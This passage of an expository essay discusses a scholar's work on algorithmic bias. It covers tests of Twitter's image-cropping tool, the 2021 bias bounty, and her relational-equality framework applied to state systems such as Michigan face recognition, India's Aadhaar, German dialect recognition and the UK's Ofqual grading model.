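Twitter's researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra then ran a much larger test, described in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They put photographs of celebrities side by side and made 10,000 comparisons for each pair of groups, which reduced the margin of error to one point. The tool selected white women over Black men 63.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent at parity. Paresh Dave reported for Reuters that the overall deviation from parity was 8 per cent in favour of women and 4 per cent in favour of white people.

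Two outside tests had similar results. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane used portraits with standardised lighting and expressions in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* (2022), and again found racial and gender bias. Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher in Lausanne, generated artificial faces and altered them slightly to see what raised their scores. The scores often rose as a face became lighter, younger, slimmer or more stereotypically feminine, although he judged these qualities himself.

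### Why such tests can mislead

Testing for bias requires deciding which cases are alike, and Lopez argues that this is especially hard with pictures. People and computer vision systems do not register the same similarities. In one experiment, a program identified a panda with just under 60 per cent confidence. Researchers then changed the pixels in a way no person would notice, and the program classified the altered picture as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence.

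The cropping tests had a version of this problem. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately instead of joining two together, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. They suspected that the dark backgrounds of many photographs had made lighter skin stand out. Prabhu and colleagues found that small changes to lighting, background or proportions could greatly change the result. Lopez concludes that a company could have designed a respectable test that found no bias.

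The two teams also disagreed about whether the tool cropped pictures of women to their bodies. Yee and colleagues found that it missed the head in no more than 3 of 100 pictures for either gender, usually because of something such as a number on a sports shirt. Prabhu and colleagues found body crops worryingly common when they used full-length pictures of women in front of backdrops covered in logos. The tool tended to crop around lettering, so the results depended heavily on which pictures the testers chose.

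Bias tests still have some value. A preference that appears in several tests with different pictures is better evidence than one found in a single test. But a percentage describes the tool's behaviour on a particular set of pictures, and is a less reliable guide to its behaviour on the millions that users upload. In her 2023 interview with the Weizenbaum Institute, Lopez said that there is no "objective" bias test, because testers' choices always reflect values and opinions.

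Her argument against repairing the tool is weaker. The tool detects contrast and colour but does not represent people as such, so she thinks it makes no sense to force demographic parity on it. That would require another program to identify each person's race and gender, which would introduce errors and dubious assumptions. But developers could instead use labelled photographs during training only, and adjust the tool until it selected each group equally often. A new background could upset that balance, but the repair is not conceptually impossible.

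Twitter's researchers had a better reason to give up on automatic cropping. Yee and colleagues argued that even with perfect parity, a machine would still determine how people appeared in their own posts. Cropping out one of two people also means something different depending on whether the caption calls them engineers or criminals, which the tool cannot take into account. In *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), Twitter agreed that people should make the decision. It began showing most pictures uncropped in May 2021. This matches Lopez's remedy for societal bias, because Twitter changed how it used the technology rather than the data.

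### The bias bounty

That summer Twitter held a "bias bounty", a competition in which outsiders looked for harms in the cropping tool. It ran from 30 July to 6 August and paid $7,000 across five prizes. Kulynych won first prize. Entrants could submit pictures and see the scores and crops, but could not inspect how the model produced them.

Lopez interprets the episode through the philosopher Michel Foucault's view that power always meets resistance and that resistance is itself part of power relations. Public criticism of bias forced Twitter to remove the tool. The company then used the same criticism to present itself as open and responsible, while most entrants worked without pay. The dates support her reading, because the competition began more than two months after Twitter started replacing the tool.

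Sasha Costanza-Chock, a scholar of design and social justice, took a kinder view. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Behind the scenes* (2021), they called the opening of the algorithm a step forward but added that companies also need internal teams working on bias and harm. Lopez acknowledges that she had only public statements and papers and could not see conflicts inside the company. In the interview, which took place after Twitter had disbanded its ethics team, she said that the team had surely done its best within corporate limits and that bias bounties might work well in future if participants got proper pay.

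## Justice between state and individual, and public writing on AI, since 2024

In *More than the Sum of its Parts*, Lopez (2024) asks what it means for justice when people cannot leave the institution they depend on. An asylum seeker, for example, cannot take her claim to another office, whereas people who disliked Twitter's cropping tool could leave the platform. Lopez compares four systems that have little in common technically: face recognition in Michigan, biometric identification in India, dialect recognition in Germany and grade prediction in the UK. In her view, the cases are alike because the people subject to these systems are in a similar position. Her evidence describes how the systems worked up to about 2023.

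### Relational equality, applied to the state

Lopez starts from relational equality, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson set out in her 1999 article "What Is the Point of Equality?". Anderson thinks justice depends on how people relate to one another, more than on distributing goods or compensating people for bad luck. People relate as equals if each accepts a duty to justify their actions by principles the others can accept, and nobody should have to "bow and scrape" to get a hearing. Distribution still matters, because a hungry person can hardly face others as an equal. But an office can pay two people the same benefit and still treat one as an inferior by making her beg for it.

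Lopez makes two changes to this theory. Anderson writes mainly about citizens, and acknowledges that non-citizens are hard to fit into a theory that defines the state as people acting collectively. Lopez includes them, arguing that a democratic community owes the same things to its citizens and to anyone else who deals with it or is affected by its decisions.

This claim is too strong, since few people think a state wrongs a tourist by denying her a vote. But Lopez needs only the narrower claim that officials owe everyone a respectful hearing and recognition as a moral equal. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) similarly argues on constitutional grounds that protections against state AI must extend to all persons.

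She also applies the theory, which concerned relations among people, to relations between people and state bodies. A police force or an employment office acts on the authority of the whole community, so Lopez regards it as a condensed form of that community. It then owes each person what people owe one another. If an employment office uses software to deal with a claimant, the software indirectly affects the claimant's relationship to everyone else.

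This second change makes "equality" harder to interpret because, as Lopez accepts, a claimant and an agency never have equal power. Equality can therefore only mean equal moral standing, which she tests by asking whether the agency respects the claimant's dignity and whether the claimant has to act submissively.

Other philosophers have applied relational equality to technology more broadly. At the same conference, Naudts's *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination* (2024) used it to examine the data-driven society and its regulation. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) is about the algorithmic intermediaries that shape people's relations with each other, and treats relational equality as one of three values, alongside liberty and collective self-determination. Unlike Lopez's account, this one can distinguish violations of liberty from violations of equality. A wrongful arrest,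 for example, violates a person's liberty even if the police treat everyone equally badly.

### Dependence and marginalisation

Lopez calls the position she has in mind "susceptibility to algorithmic disadvantage", and describes it along two dimensions.

The vertical dimension is a person's dependence on a state body for something they badly need and the body is obliged to provide, such as welfare, protection or caution. Lopez takes the idea from work on vulnerability by Catriona Mackenzie and colleagues, who distinguish the vulnerability inherent in being human from vulnerability caused by a situation. Dependence on the state is situational and may be brief. Unemployment, migration or a pandemic can put almost anyone in this position.

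The horizontal dimension is social marginalisation, a person's disadvantage relative to other people along lines such as gender, race, class and disability. Lopez treats it as a feature of social structures rather than of people's identities. By including class, she fixes a weakness of her 2021 typology, which mostly left out poverty.

Lopez gives two reasons for thinking that each dimension worsens the other. First, she draws an analogy with intersectionality. The Black women who sued General Motors ended up with less protection than the separate bans on race and sex discrimination seemed to promise, so their legal position was not simply the sum of two others. Second, she considers when a harm becomes unjust. In her view, biased systems are always undesirable and depending on the state is always uncomfortable, but people can accept dependence if institutions work well and offer effective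 remedies. She considers the injustice severe when a system keeps failing people who cannot do without it.

The analogy proves little by itself, because two kinds of social disadvantage might interact even if dependence does not. The argument therefore depends largely on the four cases.

### Robert Williams and face recognition in Michigan

The Michigan State Police have used face recognition since 2001. An investigator submits a picture, such as a still from a security camera, and the software compares it with stored photographs and returns possible matches. The police called a match an "investigative lead". According to a 2016 Georgetown Law study that Lopez cites, the database held 4 million mugshots and over 40 million photographs from driver's licences and identity cards.

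In 2020 the *New York Times* reported that police had wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, over a theft from a luxury boutique in Detroit. A face recognition search using a still from the surveillance video had returned his driver's licence photograph as one of the possible matches. The newspaper said this might be the first known case of an American wrongfully arrested because of a flawed face recognition match.

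On the vertical dimension, Williams needed nothing from the police in this matter until the software picked him out. After that, he had to comply whether or not the arrest was lawful, and his freedom depended on how carefully officers checked the match. The system created this dependence, and the police owed him caution.

On the horizontal dimension, Lopez finds racial inequality at two points. Racist policing leads to more arrests of Black people, and each arrest can add a mugshot to the database. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms in 2019, including ones that Michigan used, and found a significantly higher rate of false matches for Black people.

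These effects multiply. If a group had twice as many pictures in the database as its size warranted, and each picture were three times as likely to produce a false match, the group would get six times as many false matches. The mugshots probably had a much smaller effect than doubling, because they made up only about 9 per cent of the pictures.

Williams's case supports only part of the argument. His picture came from the licence file, so the mugshots did not produce this match. The higher error rate made a false match more likely for him than for a white man, but one case is not enough to establish that it caused this one. Lopez also notes severe procedural failings by the Detroit police, without which the match might not have led to an arrest. The case does clearly show how much a suspect depends on the checks that follow a match.

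### Food rations, asylum claims and exam grades

India's Aadhaar, established in 2009, is the world's largest biometric identification system. It links a 12-digit number to a resident's ten fingerprints, two iris scans and photograph. When someone claims a benefit, the agency sends their number and a new scan to a central authority, which answers yes or no. A 2016 law made these checks compulsory for most benefits. By 2017 they also applied to the scheme that distributes rice, wheat and other staples to households below the poverty line.

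In this case, dependence and marginalisation reinforce each other. Years of manual labour can make fingerprints unreadable, and many of the people who do that work need the rations. A failed scan can make them even poorer. In interviews that Lopez cites, women had to repeat the check disproportionately often, possibly because they did hard agricultural work as well as housework. She also cites claims that Aadhaar failures have led to deaths from starvation.

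Even a low error rate could do serious harm. If a monthly check failed at random 2 per cent of the time and households had no second chance, about 22 per cent of them would lose at least one ration in a year. In practice, failures would probably recur among people with worn fingerprints, so fewer households would lose rations but some would lose them repeatedly. Lopez demands only that agencies offer workable alternatives to Aadhaar. She reports the authority's aim of delivering benefits only to the intended people but does not weigh it against the failures.

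Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees introduced dialect recognition in 2017 and uses it when asylum seekers lack reliable papers. The applicant describes a picture aloud, and the software returns a list of possible dialects with probabilities. By 2022 it could recognise five varieties of Arabic as well as Farsi, Dari and Pashto. The office treats the result as a clue to the applicant's country of origin, and a caseworker can follow it up with targeted questions.

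Critics doubt that overworked caseworkers will treat the software's result as only a clue, a worry also raised about the AMS algorithm. Lopez adds that people who have moved repeatedly may not speak a standard dialect, and that the stress of the recording may affect their speech. When an applicant lacks documents, the software has more influence and its result is harder to rebut.

Lopez gives no error rate, but a calculation with invented figures shows how a clue can mislead. If 90 of 100 applicants tell the truth about their origin and the software wrongly contradicts 15 per cent of those 90, it contradicts 13 or 14 truthful applicants. It can contradict at most 10 untruthful ones, so most of the people facing extra questions would be telling the truth.

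In the UK, the government cancelled school exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic and told the exam regulator, Ofqual, to issue calculated grades. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. For larger groups, Ofqual's model combined the ranking with the school's past results, so an excellent pupil at a school with a weak record could be graded too low. For groups of 15 or fewer, it relied mainly on the teachers' estimates, which tended to be generous. Critics said such groups were more common in private schools, and the share of top grades rose most in those schools.

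Lopez argues that privileged pupils' good grades depended on other pupils' bad ones, because Ofqual wanted the overall distribution to resemble earlier years. This does not quite follow from the design she describes. If the model set each large group's grades from that school's own history, generous grades in a small private class would raise the national results without lowering anyone else's grade. Her claim is true only if Ofqual lowered other grades to compensate. Her criticism does not depend on this claim, however, since the limits on grade inflation still fell mostly on pupils in large groups.

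The government dropped the model in August 2020 after protests and awarded the teachers' grades, but some of the model's effects remained. In 2022 Upol Ehsan and colleagues used research in Bangladesh to show that an algorithm can leave an "imprint" after its removal.

### What the combination adds

Lopez gives no formula for "more than the sum". One way to make the claim precise is to multiply the chance that a system makes an error about someone by the harm the error does. Marginalisation mostly raises the chance, while dependence mostly raises the harm. The figures here are invented:

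| Person | Chance of an error | Harm from an error | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither dependent nor marginalised | 1% | 10 | 0.1 |
| Dependent only | 1% | 100 | 1.0 |
| Marginalised only | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |
| Both | 5% | 100 | 5.0 |

Dependence alone adds 0.9 to the expected harm, and marginalisation alone adds 0.4. If the effects added up, a person in both positions would have an expected harm of 1.4, but the product is 5.

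So the phrase can convey more than that both conditions hold, though an ordinary risk assessment could reach the same result. Lopez's more distinctive claim is that dependence and marginalisation help to produce each other. The evidence for this is good in the case of the Indian rations, where poverty contributes to both, but weak in the case of the British grades, where the pandemic made rich and poor pupils alike depend on Ofqual.

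The original intersectionality argument was also about law, which offered no remedy for a combined harm. *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), drawing on the legal scholar Aziz Huq, describes a related problem: people singled out by state AI would struggle to claim violations of equality, due process or privacy, especially because decision-makers enjoy deference. This supports Lopez's concern about remedies, but the obstacle applies to anyone singled out this way, so it does not show that people who are both dependent and marginalised face a special gap in remedies.

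The framework can rank cases only in part. Someone who is both more dependent and more marginalised than another person is more susceptible, but if one is more dependent and the other more marginalised, the framework cannot rank them because it has no scale for weighing one dimension against the other. The four cases also do not test whether it can predict harm, since critics had already identified harm in all of them. A better test would compare ration claimants who have other income with those who have none, or look at dependent people for whom a system worked well.

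Fairness metrics provide numerical measures, which Lopez's framework lacks. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes that any metric for intersecting groups should meet a condition of "minimal justice", under which the standard of fairness must not be lower for disadvantaged groups. Such a metric could help to measure how a system treats marginalised people, but it would not measure dependence, because a false match counts the same whether it unlocks a phone for a stranger or leads to an arrest.

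It is less clear whether Lopez's framework covers accurate systems. She defines susceptibility only by dependence and marginalisation, but when she explains what makes the combination so unjust, she refers to "systematic, biased malfunctioning". Taken literally, that phrase would exclude her main objection to the AMS algorithm, which holds even if the scores are accurate.

A broader reading fits Lopez's work better. In the same passage, she links how well a system functions to whether the state fulfils its obligations. An accurate forecast can fall short of that standard if officials use it to move support away from people who need it. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) also supports a reading that doesn't require a malfunction, because it argues that rules for deciding who gets a service first can themselves disadvantage people with intersecting identities,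 since each category contains very different people.

### Whether a state may use such systems at all

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that researchers often treat fairness as a comparison between people or groups. When two people get different results, the researchers ask whether the difference is fair. One measure that Lopez discusses in her thesis plan, "accuracy equity", requires a system to work equally well for every demographic group. No system can satisfy every such measure, so whether a system counts as fair depends on which measure someone chooses.

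In her fourth chapter, Lopez planned to ask whether it is just to subject dependent people to algorithmic decisions "(and others not)". The bracketed words matter in a case like SyRI, the Dutch fraud detection system, which the authorities used in poor neighbourhoods. Even if it had been equally accurate for every group there, people in richer neighbourhoods would still not have been assessed. Comparing error rates among the people it assessed would not reveal this, because there are no error rates for the others.

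The 2024 paper provides a standard for answering the question but not a general verdict. By that standard, a state may sometimes subject dependent people to an algorithm, provided that the algorithm works for them and they have effective protection when it does not. Lopez calls for caution in developing and using these systems, and offers her framework to policymakers and activists.

Lopez also allows for the opposite possibility, a duty to use efficient algorithms, which has some force too. Suppose an office can decide 1,000 claims a month by hand, with 20 wrongful refusals, or 1,500 with software, with 45 wrongful refusals. With the software, the office wrongly refuses 25 more people, but 500 more get a decision on time. People waiting for food money also depend on the office, so an argument based on dependence has to consider delays as well as wrongful refusals.

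On Anderson's account of relational equality, the office would have to justify the arrangement to each of the 45 people by principles they could accept, not by adding up gains and losses. It might manage that if they could quickly get a human review. This would be much harder if the errors kept falling on the same group and nobody listened to their objections.

State bodies in Lopez's cases made similar arguments. The Michigan police said that searching by hand would make investigations slow and costly and could put the public at greater risk. The German office cited the large number of asylum seekers and their lack of documents. Lopez quotes these reasons before the criticism, but she does not compare each system with its realistic alternative. Officials have biases too, and nobody can inspect their reasoning directly. In the UK, the alternative was teachers' estimates, which in earlier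 years had been well above pupils' actual results.

However, the efficiency argument justifies a system to dependent people only if its proponents show that the savings help them. The AMS's case also lacked this evidence.

### Generative AI and the *Merkur* column

Lopez also writes about AI for a general audience. Her "KI-Kolumne" ("AI column") began in *Merkur* in 2024. She had already published the 2021 essay on medical prediction and a 2023 essay, "ChatGPT und der Unterschied zwischen Form und Inhalt" ("ChatGPT and the difference between form and content"). The 2024 FAccT paper was the most recent published part of her thesis that ZeMKI listed in August 2026.

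Her account of susceptibility should carry over to generative AI fairly easily, because neither of its dimensions depends on the technique. If a benefits office used a chatbot to answer claimants' questions, a wrong answer about a deadline would do the most harm to someone with no other income. People writing in a second language might also get more wrong answers. The bias typology would be harder to apply, because it depends on whether data deviate from what they should represent, and the huge text collections behind a chatbot do not represent any one thing.
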